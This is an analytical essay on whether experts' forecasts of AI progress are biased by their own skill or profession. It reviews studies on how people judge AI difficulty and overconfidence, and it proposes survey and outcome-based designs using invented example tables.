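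In a 1987 study described by Dunning and colleagues, the psychologist Ziva Kunda asked students to explain why someone had succeeded or failed at professional school. Only students who hoped to go there themselves treated their own characteristics as signs of future success. This may reflect their stake in the answer, but Dunning and colleagues point out that they may also have been better students, who could reasonably use themselves as models of a good student. Anyone who surveys radiologists about AI in radiology will have the same trouble separating self-interest from knowledge, because the people with the most to lose also know the most about the work.

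Self-interest can also push forecasts up. Employees and shareholders of AI companies gain when people expect a lot from AI, and a union that wants legal protection against automation has reason to stress how capable the machines are. Believing in a comfortable limit can also hurt the believer, since a translator who wrongly thinks her job is safe may retrain too late.

Self-interest may lower some forecasts, but it doesn't explain why forecasters would put the limit at their own level. Translators of every skill level have a living to protect, so we would expect the whole profession to give late dates, perhaps with the highest earners giving the latest.

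### Reading difficulty off one's own effort

A forecaster with no stake in the answer may still judge how hard something is for AI by their own struggles. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, wrote in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that when heads of AI laboratories explain why human-level AI is decades away, they typically say that they don't know how to build it, that getting even today's results takes enormous work, and that they see every day how stupid current systems are. All of this could be true shortly before a breakthrough. Yudkowsky's example is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901, two years before they flew, that powered flight was fifty years away.

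Wright's mistake shows that even the person closest to success can misread his own difficulties, but not how often this happens, since we rarely hear about inventors who thought something was fifty years away and were right.

Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux of Harvard tested a more general version of the idea in *Human Learning about AI*. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international maths test and measured how hard each one was by the share of people who got it wrong. The 2022 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person. How hard people found a problem was unrelated to whether ChatGPT solved it.

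Dreyfuss and Raux then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance accurately, and another 222 to predict the performance of a randomly chosen person. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, participants lowered their estimates by about 6.5 points for a person and about 3.2 points for ChatGPT. The correct adjustment for ChatGPT was roughly zero. Participants also drew strong conclusions from single answers, and their opinion of ChatGPT fell further when it failed a problem that people find easy than when it failed a hard one.

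In a second experiment, with a chatbot that answers parents' questions, Dreyfuss and Raux compared wrong answers that parents had judged equally useless. For instance, a chatbot asked which car seat to buy might explain where to install the seat, or it might recommend baby food. Answers as odd as the baby food one reduced people's belief in the chatbot's ability 80% more than more understandable mistakes did. Experts who test AI in their own field see many such odd mistakes, and could easily conclude that AI is bad at everything else too.

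Judging AI by what humans find difficult is sometimes accurate. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites research in which people could often predict which images an AI would misclassify. Poor light, blur and distance make things harder to recognise for both people and AI, although AI also makes mistakes that nobody expects. People may also react less to easy mistakes than Dreyfuss and Raux found. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues had 577 people use an AI to generate diagrams and planted errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its output. People used the AI less when it made more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. However, the study measured whether people kept using the AI, and someone may think less of a tool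 but still find it worth using.

Dreyfuss and Raux also found that people who judge AI by human difficulty underrate it on problems that are hard for us and overrate it on easy ones. In another of their experiments, 117 people repeatedly chose whether to give a maths problem to a person or an AI, and saw after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best strategy was therefore to use the AI only for the hard problems. But when the AI had a name and a humanlike style, 34% of participants were giving it every problem even after 60 rounds. They apparently assumed that because it beat people at hard problems, it must also be better at easy ones. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented the AI as an impersonal black box, 15% gave it every problem.

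### Whether people measure AI against themselves

Dreyfuss and Raux measured difficulty by how many people fail, so their results concern human skill in general. We need evidence that people judge difficulty by their own performance to explain why forecasters would place AI's limit at their own level.

In January 2023, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) looked at whether people's view of their own performance shapes what they expect of an AI, in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*. They had 203 Americans answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI, with a bonus for accurate estimates of the other's score. A third of them never learned how the other had done. In this group, participants expected another person to beat them by 0.8 questions out of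 12 on average, and an AI by 3.0. If they thought they had done badly on a set, they also expected another person to score lower, but their estimates for the AI hardly changed.

Kelly and colleagues analysed the estimates with item response theory, which treats a score as the result of ability minus difficulty. A participant might assume that another person or an AI has the same ability as they do and finds the same questions hard. They might instead keep the difficulties the same and adjust only the ability, or form a separate picture of both. Adjusting only the ability best described how participants thought about other people, while forming a separate picture of both best described how they thought about AI.

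For AI, the assumption that participants used a separate picture fit their estimates only slightly better than the assumption that they adjusted only the ability. On average, the first gave participants' estimates a probability of about 11.9% and the second 11.3%, compared with 7.7% for blind guessing. (These are geometric means, calculated from the published scores.) The assumption that participants saw no difference between themselves and the AI did worse than guessing, at about 3.5%. The experiment therefore clearly shows that people don't expect an AI to perform just as they do, but it is weaker evidence that they ignore which questions they themselves find hard.

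Most people also expect computers to be good at trivia. A novelist asked about AI's ability to write novels might rely much more on her own experience, and Kelly and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people started from their own knowledge or ability when judging an AI. Still, Kelly and colleagues' own results fit with those of Dreyfuss and Raux, whose participants relied on how hard tasks are for humans only about half as strongly when judging AI as when judging people. In both experiments, people treated AI as different from a person, which makes them less likely to expect its abilities to stop where their own do.

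If forecasters judged AI by how much effort a task takes them, experts would expect machines to master their field too early, which is the opposite of the mistake critics usually complain about. A grandmaster finds chess easier than most people do, so she would expect machines to master it much sooner than a beginner who finds it baffling would.

### Failing to recognise better work

A chess player rated 1,000 can't see why a move by a 2,500 player is better than one by a 2,000 player. If he judged chess programs only by their moves, they would seem to stop improving somewhere above his own level. He might then mistake the highest level of skill he can recognise for the highest level possible.

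A forecaster's own skill might shape the limit they predict because, as Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued, much of the knowledge needed to do something well, such as building a sound argument, is also needed to judge whether someone has done it well. In their tests of humour, grammar and logic, students in the bottom quarter scored on average at about the 12th percentile but placed themselves at about the 62nd. When low scorers on the grammar test later looked through better students' answers, they didn't lower their opinion of their own work.

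Much of the gap between estimated and actual scores could arise even if low scorers are no worse than others at judging themselves. *Dunning Kruger Effect*, a later review chapter, discusses rival explanations, including random error combined with a general tendency to think well of oneself. Suppose everyone guesses that they are at the 60th percentile. People at the 12th percentile will then overrate themselves by 48 points, and people at the 88th will underrate themselves by 28, though all are equally ignorant of their own level. The test with other students' answers is harder to explain this way, and it matters most here because it concerns whether people recognise better work when they see it.

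People can often recognize work better than they could produce themselves. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, for example, workers rated some AI output superior to a human worker's. Scores also help, since even a chess player rated 1,000 can read that one program beat another 80 times out of 100. Forecasters' own skill can therefore keep them from seeing further AI progress only when the task has no clear score and they are well below the top. This could explain why a mediocre essayist thinks that AI essays have stopped improving, but hardly why a grandmaster would expect chess programs to stop at her level.

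### Expecting future AI to resemble today's

Forecasters can also set limits too low without thinking about human skill. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that people who extrapolate from current AI expect future systems to do the same things better, plus a few similar things. He reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do, which didn't mention programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions. All of these had become important by 2025. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne argued that what computers could do would depend on programmers writing rules for every contingency, but systems that learn from data soon overturned that claim.

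Anchoring on current AI could easily look like anchoring on one's own skill. When AI is about as good as the experts in a field, a forecaster who expects it to stay roughly where it is will put the limit at the human level by coincidence. Asking the same people again after AI has improved can help distinguish the two. If they had anchored on current AI, their limit should have risen with it, and it should never have depended on their own skill.

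Erdil chose his examples to make a point, and he doesn't count how often extrapolation succeeded. He also thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already do with minimal competence. His criticism applies mainly to tasks that AI can't yet do, or does very badly.

### What practitioners see that outsiders miss

Practitioners may expect less of AI because they notice problems that outsiders miss. A fluent translation of a contract looks fine to someone who can't read the original, while a legal translator sees that it has shifted a liability from one party to the other. Much of a job is also hard to put into words. A radiologist may know from experience when a scan is unnecessary, or which colleague needs a phone call instead of a report, but a test of reading scans measures neither. An outsider who sees only the test score will expect automation too soon.

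*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) did not find that knowing more about a topic, as practitioners may, makes people better at judging when AI is right. Participants read answers to multiple-choice questions from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, two language models from 2022 and 2023. They estimated the probability that each answer was correct and predicted how well they would do on each topic themselves. For GPT-3.5, people who expected to get more than half of a topic's questions right were more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one 60.0% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the others and 50% for guessing. The data gave no good evidence that the difference between the two groups was real, and expertise made no difference with PaLM 2 either.

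But the participants were ordinary American adults who rated their own knowledge, and they had little of it. When they rejected a model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time and the model's 39%. They also received a flat fee, with no bonus for accuracy. The experiment shows that thinking you know a subject doesn't make you a better judge of AI in it. Testing whether real knowledge does would require repeating the experiment with practitioners and current models.

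Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2023 study in which radiologists received good predictions from an AI but became no more accurate, because they gave the predictions the wrong weight. They didn't know how far to trust the AI, even though they surely knew things about scans that outsiders don't.

An expert can know where AI fails today without knowing how long it will keep failing. The legal translator is right about the contract, and her report is better evidence than a layman's impression. But to make a forecast, she also needs to know how quickly such errors are disappearing, which her training as a translator doesn't teach her. Inside knowledge can also lead practitioners to predict earlier automation, because they know which impressive-looking parts of their work are routine.

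### Whether clever people overrate intelligence

Some critics think the bias runs the other way. In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the software developer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski presented superintelligence as an idea that especially appeals to clever people. He imagined Stephen Hawking trying to get an unwilling cat into a carrier, and argued that being far more intelligent than the cat wouldn't help him. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, used the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress, and remarked that many people who believe it like to think.

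The research on self-serving definitions gives this some support. If ambitious people think that leadership takes ambition, clever people may well think that success takes cleverness, and so expect a much cleverer machine to succeed at almost anything. The same mechanism led the imaginary translator to underrate AI, because she prizes a skill that the machine lacks. Defining excellence by one's own strengths can therefore make a forecast too low or too high.

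Yudkowsky had already answered part of the charge in *The Power of Intelligence* (2007). He argued that people who think of intelligence as what professors have forget that brains also do the work of persuading others and making money. Under that definition, saying that intelligence matters a great deal doesn't especially flatter bookish people. Hawking could also have asked someone to put the cat in the carrier, which a cat with the same physical limits couldn't have done.

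Kelly also argues that experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. That argument is equally strong whether or not his opponents are vain about their intelligence. It seems people can overrate AI without any special love of intelligence. In a study by Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, ordinary online workers who had played 16 rounds of trivia still thought the AI was slightly better than equally accurate people. Participants in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues also generally overestimated the language models' accuracy.

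### Telling the explanations apart

Predicting that AI will stop at one's own level and predicting that it will master one's own field late probably have different causes. Critics often attribute both to vanity. Forecasters may judge a task's difficulty by the effort it takes them, or fail to recognise work better than their own, and either could tie a forecast to the forecaster's own level. Both should lead experts to expect more from AI in their field than outsiders do, because experts find the work easier and can recognise better work. Self-interest could lead a whole profession to predict dates that are too late, but it gives weak and strong practitioners much the same reason to do so.

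Paying people for accuracy should reduce motivated errors, since it gives them a reason to set their wishes aside. It should do little to reduce errors that come from ignorance, and Dreyfuss and Raux's participants misjudged ChatGPT even though they were paid to get it right. But researchers must choose a measure of success before they can pay for accuracy, and this alone would stop the translator from defining her field to suit herself. The table shows what we would expect to find if each explanation were the only one at work.

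| Explanation | Own-field gap | Skill and predicted limit | Effect of payment | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining excellence by one's own strengths | Late, mainly where quality is open to interpretation | Depends on which skills people have, more than how much | Smaller error | Underrates AI if it lacks those skills |
| Treating what AI lacks as essentially human | Little or none | No link | Smaller error | Underrates AI |
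| Protecting income or standing | Late where AI threatens jobs | No link, except through income | Smaller error, especially in public statements | Underrates AI, unless high forecasts pay |
| Reading difficulty off one's own effort | Early for experts | More skill, higher limit | Little change | Underrates AI on tasks the forecaster finds hard, overrates it on easy ones |
| Failing to recognise better work | Early for experts | More skill, higher limit | Little change | Underrates AI where there is no clear score |
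| Expecting future AI to resemble today's | None | No link | Little change | Underrates AI if it gains new abilities |
| Inside knowledge | Late or early, depending on the field | More skill, more accurate limit | Little change | Near zero for practitioners, larger for outsiders |
| Overrating intelligence | None | Follows how much people prize intelligence, not skill at the task | Smaller error if motivated | Overrates AI |

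## Testing for the bias by comparing forecasters

Researchers can test whether people expect AI to match their own profession last by asking members of several professions to forecast AI's progress in all of them. They can test whether people put AI's limit at their own level by comparing the limits that weak and strong players of the same game predict. Neither test requires waiting to see whose forecasts are right, but both can produce patterns that look like bias when the forecasters have none.

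### Asking several professions about each other

Suppose doctors, lawyers and programmers each estimate how many years AI will need to match the top practitioners in all three fields. The average answers in this table are invented.

| Forecasters | Medicine | Law | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 10 | 8 |
| Lawyers | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| Programmers | 12 | 7 | 9 |

We can split each answer into four parts:

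forecast = forecaster effect + field effect + own-field gap + noise

The forecaster effect is how late a person's forecasts tend to be across all fields, and the field effect is how long forecasters in general expect a field to take. The own-field gap applies only when people forecast their own field. Noise is the remaining variation, and these invented answers have none.

The three forecasts that people make for their own field (19, 16 and 9 years) average 14.7 years. The other six average 10.7, so the own-field gap is 4 years. Subtracting the averages works here because every profession forecasts every field, so each forecaster effect and each field effect has the same weight in both averages. If some forecasts were missing, researchers would have to estimate these effects and the gap by regression.

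Before any adjustment for their own field, lawyers give dates two years later than doctors do for every field, and programmers give dates three years earlier than doctors do. All three groups expect medicine to take five years longer than law, and law two years longer than programming. Each group then adds four years to the forecast for its own field.

Simpler comparisons hide this bias. Doctors forecast that AI will take 10 years longer to master their own field than the average of the other two, lawyers forecast 2.5 years longer, and programmers forecast half a year less. This makes doctors look very biased and programmers look modest, though all three groups added the same four years to their own field. The gaps differ because, without those extra years, everyone would expect AI to master programming first and medicine last.

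Comparing insiders with outsiders on a single field is no more reliable. Lawyers' forecasts for law are 7.5 years later than those of doctors and programmers because lawyers give later forecasts for every field. Programmers' forecasts for programming match the outsiders' average exactly, because programmers generally forecast earlier dates, which cancels out the four years they add for their own field.

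A survey of one profession can't avoid these problems. For example, *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) asked tax advisors how far AI could automate four occupations, including their own, so its results fill only one row of such a table.

Asking two professions about only their own fields isn't enough either. Doctors put medicine 9 years after law, while lawyers put it 1 year after. The 8-year difference is the doctors' gap plus the lawyers' gap. We can't divide it from these answers alone, but we can if both groups also forecast a third field, such as programming. Lawyers, who have no stake in medicine or programming, put medicine 7 years after programming. Doctors put it 11 years after, so the doctors' gap is 4 years.

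Psychologists had the same difficulty when they studied whether people think too well of themselves. Kwan, John and colleagues (2004) point out that some researchers compared how people see themselves with how they see others, while other researchers compared how people see themselves with how others see them. Confusing the two measures had led to a long debate. Kwan and colleagues divided self-perception into three parts, which are how a person sees people in general, how people in general see that person, and what remains. The remainder corresponds to the own-field gap.

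Sports judging shows a similar gap. *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (Zitzewitz, 2006) found that Olympic judges score athletes from their own country higher than other judges do. The judges seemed to adjust their bias to the stakes, the scrutiny and how subjective the scoring was. In ski jumping, they also compensated for the bias of others on the panel. Forecasters might also compensate for each other's bias. If outsiders suspect doctors of exaggerating how hard medicine is, they may give earlier dates for medicine, which makes the gap between their forecasts and the doctors' look larger.

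The model also assumes that a forecaster who gives later dates than others adds the same number of years to every field. Suppose outsiders give programming 5 years and medicine 10, while doctors, who double the outsiders' figure for every field, give 10 and 20. Doctors then put medicine 10 years after programming and outsiders put it 5 years after, which looks like an own-field gap of 5 years even though doctors gave medicine no special treatment. Analysing ratios instead of differences would remove this false gap, but it could create another if forecasters do add years.

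### What else can produce an own-field gap

Doctors may give later dates for medicine because they know more about it. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, found a way to separate knowledge from bias among scientists who review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health. A reviewer who knows an area well should help its good applications and hurt its bad ones, while one who is biased towards the area should help both.

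Li linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them. She measured quality by how often other scientists later cited the applicants' related work, including work from failed applications. Each additional permanent committee member who worked in an applicant's area raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, the same effect as raising quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. But these reviewers were also better at recognising good research in their area. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), concludes that the benefits of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias.

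The same reasoning applies to forecasts if we ask about several tasks in each field, because inside knowledge spreads the forecasts apart while bias makes them all later. Suppose AI will master contract drafting in 3 years and courtroom argument in 9, and outsiders, who can't tell which is harder, say 6 for both. Unbiased lawyers with inside knowledge would say 3 and 9. Biased lawyers without inside knowledge might say 10 for both, and biased lawyers with it might say 7 and 13.

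Li could check quality against later citations, but a survey's forecasts can't be checked yet. Inside knowledge could also make all of the insiders' forecasts later, if outsiders overlook a difficulty common to all legal work. A survey can therefore measure the own-field gap, but can't by itself show how much of it is bias.

People also choose their professions. Li notes that reviewers select the areas they prefer and then invest years in them. Someone who expects AI to take over translation soon may study nursing instead, and a translator who comes to expect it may leave. Those who remain will be unusually confident that AI won't take over translation soon, so their forecasts will differ from outsiders' even if self-interest didn't change anyone's opinion after they joined the profession.

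A similar problem arises when only some people answer the survey. Suppose half of all radiologists expect AI to match them in 10 years and half in 20, for an average of 15. If the second group is twice as likely to answer, the survey will report an average of 16.7. This creates a false own-field gap if the people who answer give especially late dates for radiology, for example because they want to tell researchers why AI can't do their job. If they give similarly late dates for every field, the forecaster effect captures the difference and there is no false gap.

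### How rational people can look biased

If most professions expect to outlast most other professions, some of them must be wrong, but that doesn't necessarily mean they are flattering themselves. Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, similarly showed that the well-known finding that most people rate themselves above average is not enough to establish overconfidence, because people who reason perfectly from limited evidence can produce the same ratings.

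*Overconfidence?* (2007), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example with 15 drivers, of whom 5 are bad, 5 are medium and 5 are good. The drivers know these proportions, but not which kind of driver they are. In their first year, 4 of the bad drivers and 2 of the medium ones have an accident, while the good ones have none. That leaves 9 drivers without an accident, of whom 1 is bad, 3 are medium and 5 are good. Each of the 9 should conclude that they have a 5 in 9 chance of being in the top third. So 60% of the drivers reasonably think they are probably better than average, though some of them are not.

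Nobody in this example has reasoned incorrectly. The 6 drivers who had accidents also know that they are probably bad, and everyone's probabilities average to exactly one third for each kind of driver.

The same example can use 15 invented professions instead of drivers. AI will master 5 of them in 5 years, another 5 in 10 years and the last 5 in 30 years. Everybody knows this, but not which professions are in which group. Members of each profession privately try today's AI on their own work. It fails in 1 of the 5-year professions, 3 of the 10-year ones and all 5 of the 30-year ones. That again makes 9 failures, so members of each of those 9 professions should think theirs has a 5 in 9 chance of being a 30-year profession.

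The 9 professions that saw AI fail should expect to last 20.6 years on average, while outsiders, who don't know the test result, should expect them to last 15, so their own-field gap is 5.6 years. The other 6 should expect to last only 6.7 years, so their gap is −8.3. Most professions have a positive gap, but the average over all 15 is zero. Counting the professions that expect to last longer than outsiders think is therefore poor evidence of bias. The average gap is better evidence, provided the survey includes professions with good and bad news in the right proportions.

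The average is reliable only if the survey asks the right question. Surveys often ask for the year by which people think AI has a 50% chance of succeeding. An outsider in our example would say 10 years. The 9 professions that saw AI fail would say 30, because they think they are more likely than not to be in the last group. The other 6 would say 5. Their gaps are +20 and −5, so the average own-field gap is now 10 years, even though everyone is still rational.

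Asking for a probability avoids this. Outsiders give a profession a 1 in 3 chance of lasting more than 20 years. People in the professions give their own either a 5 in 9 chance or no chance, and their average is also 1 in 3.

Benoît and Dubra proved that if rational people place themselves by their median belief, the number who put themselves in a top group can be at most twice the number who belong there. If 30 forecasters each came from a different profession, up to 20 could reasonably think that their own profession will probably be among the last 10 that AI masters. Benoît and Dubra checked a 1981 survey of driving against this limit and found that the Swedish answers were within it but the American ones were not. For example, 46% of the American students put themselves in the top 20% for skill, where the rational maximum is 40%.

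Stricter tests do find real overconfidence. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, gave 74 students a short practice quiz and asked how likely they were to finish in the top half on a longer one. Their answers should have averaged 50%, or at most 52% given how the payment scheme rounded them, but the average was 67%. Students who had answered all five practice questions correctly were well calibrated. They gave an average probability of 71%, and 71% of them finished in the top half. Students who had answered three or four correctly were almost as confident, but only about 40% of them finished in the top half.

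The payment gave students only a weak reason to be honest. Overstating the probability by 30 points cost them less than 54 cents on average, and some people may like betting on themselves or want to impress others. *Overconfidence and Social Signalling* used a large set of people's judgements of their own ability on two cognitive tests, and also rejected the purely rational explanation. It favoured the theory that people claim high ability to make a good impression. If so, professionals may give more biased forecasts when they expect colleagues or clients to see them.

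### Comparing the limits that weak and strong players predict

To test whether people put the limit at their own level, we need to know how skilled they are. Suppose three chess players rated 1,500, 2,000 and 2,500 predict that programs will never exceed 1,700, 2,100 and 2,500 respectively. (These are invented too, and date from a time when programs were weak.) The three predictions lie on a straight line:

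predicted limit = 500 + 0.8 × the player's rating

The slope of 0.8 means that a player rated 100 points higher predicts a limit 80 points higher. With more players, the points would scatter, and a regression would give the line that fits them best.

A slope of 0 would mean that a player's skill makes no difference to the prediction. For example, everybody might predict 2,800, a human-level limit, or everybody might predict 3,500. A slope of 1 would mean that each extra point of skill raises the predicted limit by one point. This would result if every player predicted their own rating, or if every player predicted 300 points above it.

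An intermediate slope doesn't show that each player is partly influenced by their own skill. The slope would also be 0.8 if 80% of players at each level named a limit a fixed number of points above their own rating and the other 20% all said 2,800.

Better players may predict higher limits because they know more about how much better play can get. Suppose that perfect play is at 3,600, and that players rated 1,500, 2,000 and 2,500 predict limits of 2,600, 3,300 and 3,500. The slope is 0.9, steeper than before. But the weakest player puts the limit 1,100 points above their own rating, which is too large a gap to suggest that they mistook their own skill for the best possible. The predictions also level off as they approach 3,600. We must therefore look at both the slope and how far each predicted limit is from the player's own rating, especially among weak players.

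Using one's own skill as evidence can also be reasonable. *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, a study of how people rate themselves and others, treats judging others by oneself as rational to the extent that people are alike. It measured this similarity by how well a person's self-ratings on various traits predicted the group's average ratings. The coefficient was 0.85 for moral traits but only 0.52 for sociability, so people had better grounds for judging others' morality by their own. Similarly, a player who knows only their own rating can use it as a clue to how high ratings go. Once they know that the human record is 2,882, they should learn almost nothing more from their own rating.

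Another problem is that nobody can sensibly predict a limit below what AI has already done. If programs already play at 2,000, the player who would have said 1,700 must say at least 2,000. If that player says exactly 2,000, the slope falls from 0.8 to 0.5. If programs play at 2,600, all three players must say at least 2,600, and if they all say exactly that, the slope is zero. Chess is therefore useless for a new survey, because programs now play better than any human.

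This can also make unbiased predictions look biased. Suppose programs have reached 2,450 and a grandmaster rated 2,600 thinks they will stop somewhere before the human record. Any limit she predicts will be within about 280 points of her own rating. Critics who collect predictions that top experts made just as AI was catching up with them will find many limits near the expert's own level, even if the experts never thought about their own skill.

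The survey must also cover a wide range of skill. With 100 players whose predictions typically scatter by 300 points around the line, we can estimate the slope to within about 0.15 if their ratings have a standard deviation of 400. If they are all grandmasters and their ratings have a standard deviation of only 50, the margin of error is about 1.2, so an estimate of 0.8 would be compatible with any slope from about −0.4 to 2.

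Testing people's ability is better than asking them how good they are. Benoît and colleagues point out that people's answers are ambiguous when they are unsure of their ability. For example, someone might think there is a 45% chance that their IQ is 80, a 45% chance that it is 110 and a 10% chance that it is 115. By these odds, they are probably above the average of 100, but their expected IQ is only 97, so they could reasonably call themselves above or below average.

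Self-ratings also contain errors, and people are slow to correct them. Kelly and colleagues found that repeatedly showing people their real scores on trivia questions did little to improve their later estimates of their own performance. Random errors make the slope look too shallow. If true ratings have a standard deviation of 400 and the random errors have a standard deviation of 300, a true slope of 0.8 will appear as about 0.5. Other errors can make the slope look too steep, for example if some people rate both themselves and AI generously.

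But people might base their forecasts on how good they think they are rather than how good they are. A mediocre player who believes he is excellent might predict a high limit for the reason critics suspect. Researchers should therefore test forecasters' skill and also ask them to rate it themselves.

Finally, where researchers recruit players can distort the slope. On a forum about chess programs, weak players are likely to have joined because they admire the programs, while some strong players joined just because they love chess. The weak players will then predict unusually high limits, which could hide a real link between skill and prediction.

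### A survey that could be run now

To measure the own-field gap, researchers could draw 30 professions at random from an official list of occupations, and 40 people at random from each. Without random selection, the survey might include only professions where AI has conspicuously failed. The researchers should pay participants and ask people who decline for a single forecast about their own field, to check whether their forecasts differ from the participants'. They should also interview some people who recently left each profession, since those who remain may be the most confident about it.

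The survey needs many professions because people in the same profession share experiences of AI. Doctors, for example, have all seen AI fail at many of the same things, and interviewing more doctors doesn't average that out. Suppose individual answers vary by 25 percentage points, and the professions' real gaps vary by 10. A survey of 1,200 people in 30 professions would then have an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of about 6 points. With the same number of people in six professions, the gap would have to be about 12 points to have the same chance of being detected.

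Each participant would answer the following question about a typical task in their own profession and in five others, chosen at random:

> Think of the best AI system at the end of 2036. What is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that it will do this task at least as well as the top tenth of people who do it for a living today, when expert judges compare the results without knowing who produced them?

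All forecasters must see the same task descriptions, in random order, and answer anonymously. Small changes in wording can easily shift forecasts by more than the bias being tested. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares two questions from one large survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even with the same definition, asking the question differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

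To test whether forecasters put the limit at their own level, the researchers need a separate sample from perhaps four fields where skill can be measured objectively, either by competition ratings or by work samples that are marked anonymously. The best AI should still be below at least 90% of the participants in each field, so that nearly everyone can forecast that AI will stop at their own level. The researchers could recruit 150 people per field, spread evenly from beginners to the best, and get their skill levels from existing records or test them after they have made their forecasts. Testing them first would remind them of their own level just before they name a limit.

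These participants would see the human record, the median practitioner's score and the best current AI's score, and then answer:

> Is there a level on this scale that you think no AI will exceed by the end of 2036? If so, what is it?

The scale must continue well past the human record. A question about what share of practitioners AI will outperform would cap answers at 100%, so the survey itself would create a limit at the human level. A few factual questions, such as how often the best player beats the hundredth best, would show whether stronger players know more about the top of their field.

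The researchers should publish their analysis plan before collecting answers, so they can't choose the comparison that gives the result they want. For the professions, the main result would be how much lower people's probabilities are for their own field than for others, after removing forecaster effects and field effects. The researchers should calculate the margin of error from the differences between professions, not just between individuals. They should also repeat the analysis using odds instead of probabilities, to check whether a gap appears only because some people are more cautious about everything.

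For the skill sample, the researchers should publish the slope, the distance between each person's stated limit and their own skill, and the share of people at each skill level who say there is no limit. Leaving out that last group would make belief in limits look more common than it is. If even weak practitioners name limits close to their own level, and the slope stays near 1 after allowing for what people know, the survey would be good evidence that forecasters mistake their own limits for AI's. If the slope is near 0 and most limits are close to the human record, forecasters are putting the limit at the human level, whatever their own skill.

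## Testing for the bias with outcomes and experiments

A survey can show that lawyers expect AI to take longer to master law than other people expect. Researchers have to compare the forecasts with what AI eventually does to find out who is wrong. They need experiments that change one thing about the forecasters at a time to find out why.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

The signed error of a date forecast is positive if AI succeeds sooner than the forecaster expected. The obvious test for bias is to subtract outsiders' signed error from insiders' on the same question. In the invented table of three professions, lawyers said that AI would match the top lawyers in 16 years, and the doctors and programmers said 8.5 on average. These would be the errors for three possible outcomes:

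| AI matches top lawyers in | Lawyers' error | Outsiders' error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| year 9 | +7 | −0.5 | 7.5 |
| year 12 | +4 | −3.5 | 7.5 |
| year 15 | +1 | −6.5 | 7.5 |

The difference between the two groups' errors is 7.5 years whatever the outcome. Both groups forecast the same event, so subtracting one error from the other leaves only their original disagreement. We therefore have to look at each group's error separately. If AI matches top lawyers in year 15, the lawyers were nearly right and probably knew something the outsiders didn't. If it does so in year 9, the lawyers were biased or honestly mistaken.

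Lawyers whose forecast for law is seven years too late may also be too late on other fields. Suppose they predict that AI will match the top programmers in year 10, the top lawyers in year 16 and the top doctors in year 17. AI then matches the programmers in year 7 and the doctors in year 14, so the lawyers were three years late on both. If AI matches the top lawyers in year 9, their forecast for law was seven years late, four years more than for the other fields. If it does so in year 13, they were three years late on all three, and the extra time they gave law was justified even though their date for it was wrong.

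Establishing bias requires results from several fields, because an unexpected breakthrough in legal AI would make lawyers' forecasts too late even if they were unbiased. If such surprises typically move the date by six years in either direction, researchers would need about 20 fields to have an 80% chance of detecting an average bias of four years.

Insiders can be both biased and better informed. Suppose lawyers and outsiders estimate the probability that AI will be able to do each of ten legal tasks by 2030, and it turns out to do four of them. The outsiders said 50% for every task. The lawyers said 60% for the four that AI could do and 5% for the other six, an average of 27%. Since AI could do 40% of the tasks, the lawyers underrated it by 13 percentage points on average and the outsiders overrated it by 10. But the lawyers' Brier score is 0.07 and the outsiders' is 0.25 (lower is better),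 because the lawyers knew which tasks were hard.

### Why outcomes can mislead

A forecast that AI will never do something can be proved wrong but not right, so every such forecast that has been settled was wrong. Anyone who counts only settled forecasts will conclude that people who say "never" are always mistaken, even if most of them are right.

Forecasts with dates have a milder version of this problem. Suppose people predict that AI will take 10 years to master each of three tasks, and it takes 5, 10 and 15 years. Their average error is zero, but someone who checks after six years will find only one settled forecast, which was five years too late, and may conclude that people underrate AI. Asking for the probability that AI will master each task by the same fixed date avoids this, because all the forecasts are then settled on that date.

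Forecasting errors on questions within a field also tend to be correlated. If AI learns to follow long legal arguments sooner than expected, lawyers will probably have underestimated it on research, drafting and negotiation. When errors on ten legal questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the ten questions provide about as much information as two independent ones.

Forecasters may also understand the same question differently. Outsiders might take "matching top lawyers" to mean writing better contracts, while lawyers take it to mean running a whole case. If AI writes better contracts in year 9 and runs cases in year 15, both groups were about right. Researchers should describe the test and choose the judges before anyone makes a forecast, which also stops lawyers from redefining success afterwards. The test should measure what AI can do rather than how many firms use it, because lawyers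 can influence the rules on its use and so help their own forecasts come true.

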